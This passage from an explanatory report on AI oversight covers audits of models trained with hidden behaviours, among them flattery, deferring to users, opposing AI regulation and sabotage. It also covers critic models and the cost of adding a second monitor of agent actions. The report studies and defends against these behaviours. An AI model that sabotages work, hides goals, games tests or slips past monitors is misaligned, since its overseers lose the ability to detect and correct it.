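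*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) reports a broader test on 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name up to ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The researchers used the repeated runs to measure how often a single investigation succeeds, so these figures are not comparable with the 42% from the pool.

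The results suggest that a second investigator should use a different method. One tool, Petri, supplied summaries of conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Investigators with Petri did slightly worse overall, at 30.9%, but they found different things:

| Hidden behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
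| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in one group of models, investigators that relied on conversation never found the models' opposition to AI regulation, while investigators with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words found it 88% of the time. The conversational investigator would probably have missed it again in another 16 runs. Both kinds of investigator used the same underlying model, but the tool gave it a different source of evidence.

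Some investigators in AuditBench used a good tool only a few times, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour without recognising its importance. AuditBench does not penalise an investigator for the nine other guesses on its list. If a developer pooled several such lists and treated every suspicion as a flag, the false alarms could be overwhelming.

In January 2026, Anthropic described a blind exercise with five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage its work. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three and flagged neither of the two ordinary models. The sabotaging models did not try to conceal the sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate error rates. The exercise had no separate results for the human and the agent, so it does not show what each contributed.

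### A model assigned to object

Another approach is to have one model argue against the leading explanation. Unlike an independent second reader, this critic has to know the verdict it is arguing against.

In 2024, Ke and colleagues had GPT-4 play several members of a medical team, including a devil's advocate, on 16 cases that doctors had misdiagnosed because of cognitive biases. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. After the discussion, the best version of the team had the right diagnosis among its top two in 61 of the 80. Because every first diagnosis was wrong, the experiment could not measure how often a critic turns a right diagnosis into a wrong one. Some or all of the improvement could also have come from the other roles on the team, or from allowing two answers in the final score.

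Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, released in 2025, has one model play a panel of five doctors. One of them, "Dr Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Microsoft tested the system on 304 difficult published cases in which it had to request information step by step. OpenAI's o3 was right about 80% of the time with the panel and about 79% without it, though its tests cost far more without the panel. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when Microsoft pooled several panels.

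The panel's main benefit over o3 alone was therefore cheaper testing, and the doctor assigned to encourage that was one of the other four, not Dr Challenger, the critic. The published versions of the panel differ in their budgets and in how many panels they pool, so comparing them does not isolate Dr Challenger's effect. Neither experiment shows that the critic caused the gain.

A critic assigned to object will do so whether the verdict is right or wrong, so the objection itself has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's mind unless it comes with new evidence. But a critic that attacks every verdict of "benign" may simply make the monitor flag more often. The instruction to consider the opposite could have the same effect.

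A developer could reduce this risk by telling the monitor that the critic was required to object, and by requiring the critic to cite something checkable. In the deleted-test case, "the user added this test yesterday" gives the monitor a fact to check and could change the verdict, while "the agent may be hiding a bug" adds nothing.

To find out whether a critic helps, a developer could compare three arrangements that use the same amount of computing: a monitor with a critic, a monitor that rereads the transcript in a fresh context, and two monitors that don't see each other's verdicts. The test needs both right and wrong first verdicts, so that the developer can count harmful changes (right to wrong) as well as helpful ones (wrong to right).

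### Choosing and paying for a second monitor

As the audit of the Bitcoin system suggested, a second monitor should start from the original transcript and open files itself, without seeing the first monitor's verdict or the evidence gathered with that verdict in mind.

The best second monitor is the one that catches the most misbehaviour the first one misses, at a tolerable false alarm rate. It may not be the most accurate model available, or one from a different company. A developer can find it by running each candidate on the first monitor's known misses, and on a large set of ordinary benign transcripts to measure false alarms. The misses should come from fresh examples, because a candidate chosen on a handful of old ones may just have been lucky.

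Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, and the extra false alarms may take more human time than the second reading saves. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are misbehaviour. Suppose also that 1,000 of the actions are hard to undo, including 30 of the 100 that are misbehaviour. Both monitors have the error rates used above, their errors are independent, and the second reads only what the first has passed. All these numbers are invented.

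| | Second monitor covers every action | Second monitor covers only actions that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Second readings | 94,925 | 928 |
| Misses prevented | 16 | 4.8 |
| Extra false alarms | 4,745 | 46 |
| Extra false alarms per miss prevented | 297 | 10 |

Covering every action is worthwhile only if a miss is about 300 times as bad as a false alarm, even ignoring the computing required. For actions that are hard to undo, the ratio needed is only about 10, because misbehaviour is more common among them. Missing misbehaviour in these actions also does more damage.

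If the monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.56, the second monitor would prevent fewer misses and add fewer false alarms, so the last row would stay the same. But preventing one miss would take more second readings, about 440 instead of about 190 among the actions that are hard to undo.
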